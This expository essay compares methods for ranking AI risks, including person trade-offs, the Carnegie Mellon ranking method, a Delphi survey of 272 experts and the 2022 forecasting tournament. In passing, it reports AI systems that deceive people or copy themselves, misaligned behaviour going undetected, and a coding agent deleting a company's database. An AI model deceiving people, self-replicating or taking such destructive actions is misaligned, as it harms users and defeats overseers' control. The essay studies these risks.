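Health economists have a more direct way to find a rate of exchange, called the person trade-off. People say how many outcomes of one kind have the same social value as a given number of another kind (Nord 1995, *The Person-trade-off Approach to Valuing Health Care Programs*). For AI risks, the question could be: "One programme will prevent 100 deaths. Another will prevent a number of wrongful job rejections. How large must that number be for you to find the programmes equally worthwhile?" If someone answers 50,000, they give one death the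 same weight as 500 wrongful rejections.

Many people find it hard to come up with such a number unaided, so one version used in health research begins with two groups of 100 patients. The respondent chooses which group to treat, and the researchers then enlarge the other group step by step, up to a million people if necessary, until she can't decide between them.

Health researchers have used person trade-offs to compare diseases. They give each condition a disability weight between 0, for full health, and 1, for death. If people think curing 4,000 patients of a condition is worth as much as saving 1,000 lives, the condition gets a weight of 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. Researchers then multiply the weight by the years people live with the condition and add the years of life lost to early death to get a single figure for the harm a disease does.

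That figure depends on whom the researchers asked, so it isn't a plain measurement of severity. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recounts that ten health experts valued 483 states of health for the 1996 Global Burden of Disease study. Critics objected to letting so few specialists decide for everyone, and later versions used the answers of more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries. *Review of disability weight studies* (Haagsma, Polinder and colleagues, 2014) found that the alternative weights other researchers had produced since 1996 differed in who judged the conditions, how the researchers described them and which valuation method they used.

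The original study also gave different weights to years of life at different ages, and less weight to future harm than to present harm. *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996* states that measuring the burden of disease "is not a morally neutral exercise", and describes the openness of the global study's value choices as a strength. Saeri and colleagues also made a value choice when they put deaths and dollars on one severity scale in their Delphi survey. It is safer to collect severity in deaths, dollars or people affected first, and then convert these into a common unit with weights that readers can see and replace.

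Nord found the person trade-off attractive in theory but demanding in practice. Answers contained so much random error that researchers needed fairly large groups, and the wording of the question could influence the result. A study with a dozen AI safety researchers and a dozen ethics researchers could therefore find a difference in their average weights that was due only to random error.

Insensitivity to the number of victims is more damaging, because large numbers separate catastrophic harms from everyday ones. Suppose a respondent says that 1,000 deaths are as bad as 500,000 wrongful rejections, and that a million deaths are as bad as a million rejections. Her rate has fallen from 500 rejections per death to one. If she expects an attack to kill five million people and software to wrongly reject ten million, the first rate makes the attack 250 times as bad as the rejections, and the second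 makes it half as bad. Her whole ranking could depend on which question the researcher chose. She probably didn't grasp the larger number, though she may really think that each additional death matters less than the last. The researcher can show her both answers side by side and let her revise them.

Other respondents refuse to trade at all. One may say that no number of lost jobs could be as bad as a death. Another may say that freedom from discrimination is a right, and that saving lives elsewhere doesn't excuse a government from respecting it. In the version that stops at a million people, the rate can't go above 1,000,000/100 = 10,000, so a researcher who records a refusal as the maximum assigns the respondent a finite rate when she has rejected any rate. Excluding her would bias a comparison between disciplines if people who think in terms of rights are more common in one than in another.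 The researcher should record the refusal as an answer and ask for the reason.

A follow-up question about a small probability can show how firmly someone refuses to trade one harm against another. If a respondent says that no number of wrongful rejections could be as bad as a death, the researcher can ask whether the government should let ten million people be wrongly rejected to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a single death. If the respondent says no, he accepts some trade-off, and the researcher can look for it. If he says yes, no evidence would change his ranking unless it showed that the risk was zero.

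### The Carnegie Mellon ranking method

Trade-off questions break a judgement into parts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know whether those parts agree with what people conclude when they look at whole risks. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes their method. Experts first define the risks, choose the attributes people need to compare them, and describe each risk on a summary sheet with a standard layout. Members of the public or other groups then use the sheets to rank the risks.

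The researchers tested the method on an invented school, Centerville Middle School, with 22 risks to its pupils' health and safety. Participants received the sheets and a large chart that ranked the risks on each attribute separately. They worked alone and in small groups, and ranked the risks in two ways.

In the holistic procedure, participants rank the risks from most to least worrying. In the multiattribute procedure, they say how much each attribute matters to them. The researchers multiply those weights by each risk's scores on the attributes and add up the results to produce a second ranking. If the two rankings are close, the weights probably capture what the person cares about. If they are far apart, either the weights are wrong or the listed attributes leave out something that matters to that person.

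*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) reports the results of this test with 218 risk managers. The two rankings agreed reasonably well, for both individuals and groups. Participants were very satisfied with how their groups reached decisions and with the resulting rankings. Different people and groups produced similar rankings, although they did not always agree on how important each attribute was.

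This is what Dawes's work on weights would predict, and it suggests that people with somewhat different values can reach much the same ranking once they share the same facts. We can't assume the same of AI risks, because the participants all managed risks professionally and none of the risks in a school could threaten a civilization. The participants also had sheets on which experts had already settled the likelihoods, whereas experts disagree about the likelihood of AI catastrophe. Lundberg (2013), in *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology*, applied the method to homeland security, which is somewhat closer to the AI case, and judged it suitable there because people's rankings were consistent enough and similar enough to each other.

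For AI risks, the sheets could instead be used to measure the belief share directly. Participants would rank the risks first using their own beliefs, and then again with a sheet that gives everyone the same probabilities to assume. Group discussion of the sheets can't provide this measurement, because people might also change their values or give in to the majority.

### A questionnaire for AI risks

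The pieces above fit together into a short questionnaire. The one below covers the pathogen attack and biased hiring, and it begins with definitions.

"An *attack* is the deliberate release of a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, killing more than a million people worldwide between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030. A *wrongful rejection* is a case in the same period where an employer's screening software turns down a qualified applicant because of race or sex."

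1. "What is the probability of an attack? Give your best estimate, and the lowest and highest figures that you would consider reasonable."
2. "If there is an attack, how many people will it kill, on average across the ways it could happen? How many wrongful rejections will there be?"
3. "One programme will certainly prevent 1,000 deaths from an attack. Another will certainly prevent some number of wrongful rejections. What number would make them equally worth funding? If no number would, please explain why." The respondent then answers again for a million deaths.
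4. "Set aside your own forecasts. Assume a 1% chance of an attack that would kill five million people, and ten million wrongful rejections for certain. A funder can completely prevent only one of these harms, at the same cost. Which should it prevent? At what probability of an attack would you change your mind?"
5. "Now go back to your own forecasts. Which harm should the funder prevent?"

Defining the terms takes more work than writing the questions. Someone has to decide whether an AI system "helped", and nobody keeps a register of wrongful rejections, so researchers should name in advance the body whose findings or estimates they will use.

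Question 1 calls for a number because of Rudner's point that a verdict also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. MacCoun (1998) gives the general formula for the threshold:

p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger).

MacCoun reports that in experiments with mock jurors, researchers predicted verdicts better when they calculated the conviction threshold, p*, from how much each juror minded convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one than when they asked jurors directly how sure they needed to be. Even the better estimates predicted verdicts rather poorly. The low and high figures in Question 1 show whether a respondent has taken her best estimate from the cautious end of her range.

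The averages in Question 2 matter because expected harm is calculated from the average death toll, which can be far from the most likely one. If an attack has a 90% chance of killing one million people and a 10% chance of killing 41 million, the most likely toll is one million but the average is five million.

Question 3 is a person trade-off with a check for insensitivity to numbers. But even a consistent respondent may equate a million deaths with a billion rejections, which is hard to picture. Question 4 avoids such large numbers by letting her vary the probability of the attack instead. It also stipulates that the two harms are equally preventable and cost the same to prevent. Otherwise, someone could prioritize the hiring harm only because she thinks nobody knows how to stop the attack.

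### Two invented respondents

Erin and Farid are invented, and so are all their answers.

| | Erin | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an attack | 2% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 5 million | 2 million |
| Wrongful rejections | 10 million | 20 million |
| Rejections as bad as one death | 500 | 1,000 |
| Choice with stipulated facts | Attack | Attack |
| Probability at which the choice changes | 0.4% | 0.2% |
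| Choice with own forecasts | Attack | Hiring |

To see whether the parts predict the whole, a researcher calculates each respondent's priority for the attack, with the weight now split into severity and moral weight:

priority = probability × deaths × rejections per death / wrongful rejections.

For Erin this is 0.02 × 5 million × 500 / 10 million = 5. For Farid it is 0.001 × 2 million × 1,000 / 20 million = 0.1. A priority above 1 means preventing the attack should come first, so both results match the choices in the last row.

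The answers to Question 4 are also consistent with their other answers. With the stipulated facts, the attack and the rejections are equally bad when the probability is 10 million / (5 million × rejections per death). This gives 0.4% for Erin and 0.2% for Farid, which match their stated figures. If a respondent's stated figure were far from the calculated one, the researcher would know that at least one of the respondent's answers was unreliable.

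Farid and Erin disagree because their forecasts differ. Farid gives a death twice as much weight as Erin does, and on the same facts he would put the attack first at a lower probability than she would. A reader who saw only their final choices might wrongly conclude that he cares less about mass death.

Erin's priority is 50 times Farid's. On a logarithmic scale, the belief share, which is the part of this gap due to the 20-fold difference between their probabilities, is 77%. Their forecasts of severity account for another 41%, because Erin expects two and a half times as many deaths and half as many rejections. The difference in moral weight contributes −18% because it narrows the gap. On a linear scale, the belief share would be 39% if both adopted Erin's probability and 97% if both adopted Farid's.

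Suppose Erin also gave 0.2% as the lowest reasonable probability and 5% as the highest. Her priority would then range from 0.5 to 12.5, and at the low end she would rank hiring first. Her own uncertainty about the facts is enough to reverse her ranking, so debating the evidence could be useful to both her and Farid.

### When the parts do not predict the whole

Another invented respondent, Gita, gives the same forecasts as Farid and answers Question 3 by saying that 1,000 deaths are as bad as a million rejections. The formula gives her a priority of 0.1, yet she ranks the attack first. In Question 4, she says she would change her mind only if the probability fell below 0.05%, which implies that one death in a huge attack is as bad as 20,000 rejections. At that rate, her priority is 0.001 × 2 million × 20,000 / 20 million = 2, which is consistent with her ranking.

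Gita must be counting something in a catastrophe besides the deaths, and the researcher has to ask her what it is. She may expect a large attack to cause panic, wars or the collapse of governments, which is a forecast that Question 2 didn't cover. Or she may think that killing millions at once is morally worse than the same number of separate deaths, which is a value judgment.

Some respondents will not accept the stipulated facts in Question 4. A critic who considers the attack a fantasy may refuse to imagine a 1% chance of it, or may tick "hiring" as a protest. To detect this, researchers can randomly assign respondents a stipulated probability of 0.01%, 1% or 10%. If the share choosing the attack is the same in all three groups, either very few people have a switching point in that range or many are ignoring the stipulation. The switching probabilities that respondents state can help to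 distinguish these two explanations.

Question order could matter too. After four numerical questions, people may calculate their answer to Question 5 instead of giving the ranking they already had. Researchers can guard against this by giving Question 5 first to half the sample. They can then calculate each person's ranking from the components and see how closely it correlates with the ranking that person gave, as in the Carnegie Mellon studies. A long list of risks makes this a much better test, because with only two harms, random answers would match the formula half the time. Where the correlation is weak, a belief share calculated from the components reflects the formula more than how people actually rank the risks.

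## Surveys that ask AI experts for likelihood and severity

Few surveys have compared AI risks with one another. Most have asked about the danger from AI as a whole, according to Saeri and colleagues. Their Delphi study covered 24 risks. For most of them, it reports both a forecast of how severe the harm will be and the number of experts who worry about that risk most, so readers can see where forecasts and priorities differ.

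### How the Delphi study worked

The researchers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, accepted people with at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. They wrote to people in a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 163 completed the survey. The final panel of 272 came from 37 countries, but 79% were in Europe or North America. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors, government policymakers and risk specialists from financial companies. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its dangers, and the researchers accept that this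 may have raised the estimates.

The 24 risks come from an existing taxonomy, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. They include discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the five years to September 2030. Ten points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The first round took place in September 2025, followed by rounds of revision in October and November, and 214 people completed all three.

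Dividing points across levels of harm is better than giving a single rating from one to five, because an expert can show that they think a risk will probably do little harm but might kill millions.

The researchers defined the levels for ten kinds of harm. The table gives four of them, slightly shortened.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
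| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
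| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

### The main results

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030. These five had the highest average severity:

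| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Experts who chose it as a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Not among the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
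| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Not among the top five |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can deceive people, hack, design weapons or copy themselves, whether the harm comes from misuse, accident or the system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing each other and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

The percentages are averages, and the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was. If nine experts say 5% and a tenth says 60%, the average is 10.5%, so a panel average above 10% doesn't mean that most of the panel put the chance above 10%. Adding the percentages also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several risks.

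Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But their questions used much higher thresholds, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the gap is weak evidence of who is more pessimistic.

With pragmatic mitigations, the average severity of each risk fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

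Competitive dynamics fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, while dangerous capabilities fell by a little under half. The experts may think it is easier to slow a race than to contain a capability. One wrote that there are "very easy things industry can do to cool race dynamics", and suggested that developers could set up a mutual insurance company to police each other. Saeri and colleagues warn that larger drops may also reflect higher starting points. That can't be the whole explanation, because competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities and fell about as far. But the two risks had partly different raters, so the comparison is only suggestive.

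The choice of scenario can change a ranking even if nobody's forecasts or values differ. Someone who assumes that governments will act has reason to rank environmental harm (12%) above competitive dynamics (7%). The experts may not have pictured the same mitigations, because the researchers kept the description short to avoid steering them. One expert on power centralization assumed that mitigations would target safety but not competition. An expert on cyberattacks imagined all sides acquiring the same AI tools until attack and defence balanced.

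### A small chance of catastrophe on the 1–5 score

To get a severity score, the researchers multiply the number of each level by its probability and add up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic:

0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

The severity scores rise in equal steps, but the threshold for severe financial loss is 100 times that for substantial loss, and the threshold for catastrophic loss is 1,000 times that for severe loss. In the example, catastrophe contributes 0.25 of the 2.55 points, or about a tenth. In dollars, it would contribute more than three quarters of the expected loss, even if it cost only the minimum $100 billion and every milder outcome cost the maximum for its level.

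A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of negligible harm scores 1.8, while a risk that is certain to do substantial harm scores 3.0. If the harm is deaths, the lower-scoring risk causes at least 200,000 deaths on average, over 2,000 times as many as the other risk's maximum of 99.

In the study, for example, an expert on discrimination put 70 points on substantial harm, 30 on severe harm and none on catastrophe, for a score of 3.3. A risk that will be either catastrophic or negligible would need a 57.5% chance of catastrophe to score as high.

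The score treats each step up the scale as equally bad, so going from injuries to dozens of deaths counts as much as going from hundreds of thousands of deaths to millions. Hardly anyone would agree with that if asked. The catastrophe percentages are more useful to anyone who cares mainly about catastrophes. Dangerous capabilities and false information are almost tied on average severity, at 3.49 and 3.44, but the chance of catastrophe is about two thirds higher for dangerous capabilities. The 95% confidence intervals for that chance overlap slightly (16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information).

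Readers can also replace the numbers from one to five with their own weights, since the online charts described in MIT FutureTech's *Delphi findings* include the percentage for each level. They couldn't do this if the experts had given only a single rating.

The weights can't be undone within the top level, though, because it includes everything from a million deaths to human extinction. Ben, the invented expert who ranks a pathogen attack first because of all the people who might never live, would fill in this part of the questionnaire the same way as someone who made the same forecasts but gave future people no thought.

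The most extreme case in the experts' comments concerns the welfare of AI systems. One expert was more than 99.999% sure there was no risk, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, people might suddenly cause far more suffering than all factory farming in history. On the 1–5 score, that answer is almost the same as "no risk". None of the ten kinds of harm included harm to AI systems, so the researchers left AI welfare out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings to mean that it is unimportant.

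### Deaths, dollars and rights on one scale

The rate of $100,000 per death applies only to the thresholds for catastrophe. Severe harm begins at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is a rate of $1 million per death.

The catastrophe rate resulted from a practical fix. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. When six experts tried out the questionnaire, some pointed out that this was too low, since some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. Because the other threshold was a million deaths, the change raised the implied value of a death from $10,000 to $100,000. It also left a gap in the scale, and one panel member asked where to put a loss of between $10 billion and $100 billion.

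The rights columns also contain weights, since they put institutionalized discrimination on the same level as 1 to 99 casualties, and apartheid-like conditions on the same level as anything up to a million deaths. Dev, the invented expert who thinks a society owes most to the people it already mistreats, would probably place institutionalized discrimination higher. The questionnaire has no trade-off question, like those in swing weighting, where he could say so. If he follows the definitions, his answer won't reflect his values, but if he moves points up a level to express them, he will seem to expect more discrimination than he does.

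Saeri and colleagues asked how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and concluded that a better scale would need its own Delphi study. Many critics of AI might also have difficulty comparing such harms, so two experts' points could differ because of their values, even though the question asks only for a forecast.

Readers also can't correct these weights afterwards, because the points don't show which kind of harm an expert had in mind. On power centralization, one expert calculated what investors would lose if the dominant companies drove new AI laboratories out of business, and arrived at a severe harm of $100 million to $10 billion. Another, explaining a choice of top concerns, imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government for surveillance, which is a concern about rights rather than money.

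### Everyday harms above the catastrophic threshold

The scale is also hard to use for comparing catastrophic and everyday harms. A loss of $100 billion over five years is $20 billion a year, and several experts used that annual figure. One wrote that AI financial scams already exceed it, and another said the same of cyberattacks that involve AI. For these experts, a catastrophe only requires criminals to carry on as they are, without a new kind of attack or a more capable system.

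One panel member pointed out that job losses could also count as "catastrophic", because a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. The expert called the question "severely flawed" because they thought this could easily happen in a future that was going well overall.

Some of the probability behind the "18 of 24 risks" figure is for large totals of ordinary losses, so the figure is not a count of ways for AI to kill a million people. The published averages do not show how much of the probability is for such losses, and neither do the selected comments. The researchers chose up to five comments per risk for being representative, distinct, concrete and clear, and did not count how many experts reasoned in each way.

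Two experts who agree on how likely a harm is, and perhaps on its moral weight, can still rate its severity differently if only one of them adds up the harm across incidents. Suppose both forecast the same number of frauds over five years. One may count their total harm and put fraud in the same category as an engineered pandemic, while the other may think of each fraud as a small crime. This complicates the usual picture of two camps, one worried about rare catastrophes and the other about everyday harms.

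Experts also differed over what to compare AI with. One gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function from blood tests. It overestimates the function of some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths or only the increase over what would happen without the formula. The alternative might be an expensive test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover.

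Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the study's results on a forum, where a reader, Vasco Grilo, raised a similar doubt. He asked whether the probabilities would be much lower for AI alone than for all sources of risk. If not, he suggested, AI may not have added to the risks, and may only be associated with them because people now use it almost everywhere. This worry is reasonable, because the experts who commented on scams and cyberattacks count losses to crimes that existed long before AI.

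Some risks also cause others, which complicates the ratings. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. One expert gave lack of transparency only a low chance of harm, reasoning that any damage belongs under other risks, while another counted deaths from plane crashes and medical misdiagnosis. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery told Burnham that competitive dynamics are "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". At least one expert raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after reading comments that traced severe harms back to racing. That expert may not have come to expect more harm in total, since moving expected harm there from another heading would also raise the ratings.

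### Severity and concern

For the question about top concerns, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that they were "most concerned about causing harm over the next 5 years". If each had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen any given risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, so almost three quarters of the experts did not choose even the most popular risk. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, disinformation and influence campaigns with 22.1%, and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality with 21.6% each.

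Some of these are also near the top by severity, but overreliance on AI, which came eighth among the top concerns, came only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may come to mind more easily, or that experts may care about things the severity scale doesn't capture.

Both explanations are plausible, but the two questions about overreliance also went to different groups. Only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while the whole panel could choose it as a concern. If the other 161 worry about it more than the specialists do, the two rankings will differ even if everyone ranks risks purely by expected harm. Anyone with the individual answers could check this by comparing the two rankings among the 111 specialists alone.

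The scale may also miss what is bad about overreliance. An expert who chose it described a gradual, silent loss of human judgment that is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. That harm doesn't fit easily into any of the ten columns because it has no obvious death toll or monetary cost, and much of it could come after 2030. The top-concerns question specified the same five years, but experts could still give extra weight to lasting harms when answering it.

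The comments also show that the experts used different criteria. The expert who chose overreliance left out privacy breaches and other highly probable harms because they expected that governments and companies would probably control them. Another chose the loss of human agency partly because they expected few people to work on it, even though the next five years might be the only chance to prevent the worst outcomes. A third weighed likelihood against the scale of harm. A fourth chose biased performance, scams and polluted information because they were already happening and did not depend on "speculative breakthroughs".

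The expert who left out privacy breaches may still think they are likely and important. Answers to the top-concerns question therefore combine judgments about likelihood, severity, moral weight and what people can fix. They measure experts' priorities fairly well but reveal little about the reasons for them.

### Which disagreements are about facts

The Delphi panel also rated how vulnerable seven types of people and organizations were to each risk, and how responsible each type was for dealing with it. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable. It gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. In a separate question about 14 sectors of the economy, it rated information, finance and national security most exposed.

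Saeri and colleagues describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to which risks. They describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. Their example is whether companies that supply computing power and data should be held responsible for harms that arise when many AI systems interact, which depends on how much blame distant contributors deserve.

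The researchers based these labels on the nature of the questions and did not test them. The experts' comments suggest that the labels are too simple. The questionnaire defined responsibility as a mixture of an obligation to act, the ability to act, and a causal role in the harm. Only the obligation is clearly a matter of values. One expert thought the rest of the panel had misunderstood how hard it is for developers of general-purpose models to prevent AI from polluting the information people rely on, and wanted to hold the companies that deploy the models more responsible. This is mostly a disagreement about what is technically possible, which evidence could settle.

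Other experts disagreed about what the survey's terms meant. One called regulators minimally responsible for AI scams, in the same way that judges aren't responsible for the crimes they try. Someone who rates regulators as highly responsible may still agree with this expert about everything regulators should do. Another expert denied that users are exposed to security attacks on AI systems, because attackers target developers and deployers, and users only suffer the consequences. That disagreement is about the definition of vulnerability, but it would look factual in the ratings.

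When rating severity, the experts disagreed most about how probable catastrophe was. They differed more over AI welfare, misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralization than over harms such as cybercrime, where past cases provide some guidance. The researchers set consensus thresholds for vulnerability and responsibility but not for severity, because the experts had rated severity with distributions instead of single ratings.

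Many of the reasons experts gave about misalignment were factual. Some argued that today's systems have no goals of their own. One expected that by 2030 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. This expert also thought misaligned behaviour might go undetected at first. Another predicted many limited systems, each pursuing a narrow aim such as profit or user engagement. That expert therefore expected many small failures and put less weight on the extremes than someone who feared a single superintelligence would.

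Even here, part of the dispute was about the meaning of words. One expert argued that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own checklist is pursuing a goal in conflict with a human's. A sceptic could agree about what the agent did and still say that it has no goals. But most of these experts disagreed about what AI systems will be able to do and how they will fail, and we will learn some of the answers over time. This is some evidence that differing beliefs account for a good part of the disagreement over catastrophe. It isn't enough to estimate the share, because nobody asked the same experts how they would rank the risks if they accepted each other's forecasts.

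### Why the results cannot compare disciplines

The study can't show whether lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists expect different things from AI. The published profile of the panel gives region, type of employer, gender and areas of expertise, but not academic discipline. The online charts that MIT FutureTech describes sort the answers by risk, not by respondents' backgrounds.

Experts rated severity only for risks in their own areas, so knowing everyone's discipline would not be enough to explain why ratings differed between risks. If security researchers gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe and legal scholars gave discrimination 10%, cyberattacks might be more dangerous, or security researchers might be more pessimistic. Both groups would have to rate both risks to separate these explanations. The number of experts per risk also varied widely, from 34 for environmental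 harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

Saeri and colleagues add that people may be especially worried about the subject they work on. If so, severity ratings would be too high for every risk, but not necessarily by the same amount. A risk whose specialists mostly campaign against it could get a higher rating than one whose specialists mostly build products.

The top-concerns question avoids this problem because everyone could choose from the full list. If researchers knew respondents' backgrounds, they could compare the choices of different groups directly and see whether the groups have different priorities, but they still couldn't separate the mixed motives behind each choice.

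Reanalysing the severity ratings might reveal more. The study's data are public, and areas of expertise could serve as a rough substitute for discipline if the files link them to individual answers. Each expert claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks on average, so these areas overlap a lot. Misaligned AI was claimed by 125 people and discrimination by 100. Among everyone who rated misalignment, an analyst could compare those who also claimed expertise in discrimination with those who did not. Both groups would have rated the same risk on the same scale, so a difference between risks could not explain a gap between their ratings.

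The comparison would have weaknesses. People who know about both subjects may not be typical of either field, and experts on discrimination may be engineers, lawyers or philosophers. The groups might also give different ratings because they use the scale differently, for example if one adds up everyday losses and the other pictures a single disaster. The survey did not ask how the groups weigh a death against an unjust rejection, so researchers would need to add a question to find out.

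## The 2022 tournament between superforecasters and domain experts

The experts in the Delphi study rated only the risks they knew about, so their severity ratings can't show whether two groups see the same risk differently. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and domain experts estimated the probabilities of the same catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the tournament from June to October with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. Forecasting closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the results reflect only what participants thought at the time.

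### How the tournament worked

All participants forecast the main risks, such as the chance that AI or nuclear war would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 questions about nearer developments, such as how much developers would spend on training their largest AI system. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger said the organizers had spent about six months on definitions because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction.

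Participants first made their forecasts in private. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their answers. In the third stage, superforecasters and experts worked on the same teams, and in the fourth, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. As in a Delphi study, participants revised forecasts they had first made independently, but here they also argued with each other directly. They explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all.

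Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For questions with answers due in 2024 or 2030, the organizers set money aside and promised to pay it out by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people expect to earn the most by reporting what they really think. A $10 bonus paid in 2100 would give participants little incentive, so for the distant questions they gave their own forecasts unrewarded, then predicted for money what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Most of the published medians are of the unrewarded forecasts.

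Karger and his collaborators had tested ways of paying forecasters on 1,500 members of the public. A third of them made forecasts without a reward, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid one. All the questions resolved soon, so the experiment can't show that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers works for questions about 2100.

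The organizers also offered cash prizes to encourage good arguments. Participants chose the winners by voting for the teammates who had written the most useful comments and explanations.

To find experts, the team wrote to people at universities, companies and think tanks, and asked its contacts to pass the invitation on. More than 500 people applied. Two analysts judged the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third helped settle disagreements. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning qualified people who were willing to take part rather than a random draw from any profession. The team chose more experts on AI than on climate change because it had more questions about AI. Even so, only 29 AI experts answered the question about extinction.

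About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out before the end of the four-month tournament, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023).

### The forecasts for AI

The organizers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period. Extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts for harm caused by AI.

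| Event | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The groups disagree more about 2030 if their estimates are compared by ratio, but more about 2100 if they are compared by difference. The experts thought extinction by 2030 was 200 times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both estimates were so small that they differed by only 0.02 percentage points. For 2100, the ratio was much lower and the difference was 2.6 percentage points.

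The experts' probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was a quarter of their probability of catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was a little under a fifth. The groups therefore disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to kill 800 million people in that period, and much less about how likely a disaster on that scale was to kill everyone.

Estimates varied enormously within each group. Among superforecasters who did not answer zero, the highest estimate for extinction by 2100 was 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far lower. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 covered about ten orders of magnitude. The eightfold gap between the two groups' medians is small compared with these ranges, and knowing which group someone belonged to would not have helped much in guessing their estimate.

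### What a fixed outcome rules out

Every participant estimated the probability of the same death toll by the same date. Two people who agree on that probability should give the same answer, even if one thinks extinction is the worst possible outcome and the other counts only the deaths as a loss. The difference between 3% and 0.38% is therefore a disagreement about likelihood, unless participants' values influenced their estimates.

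Cautious experts in the tournament may have reported the highest probabilities they thought reasonable. Doing so would cost them money on the questions for 2024 and 2030, where the scoring rule penalizes it, but not on the questions for 2100. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people inflate their probabilities this way, but the tournament had no way to detect it.

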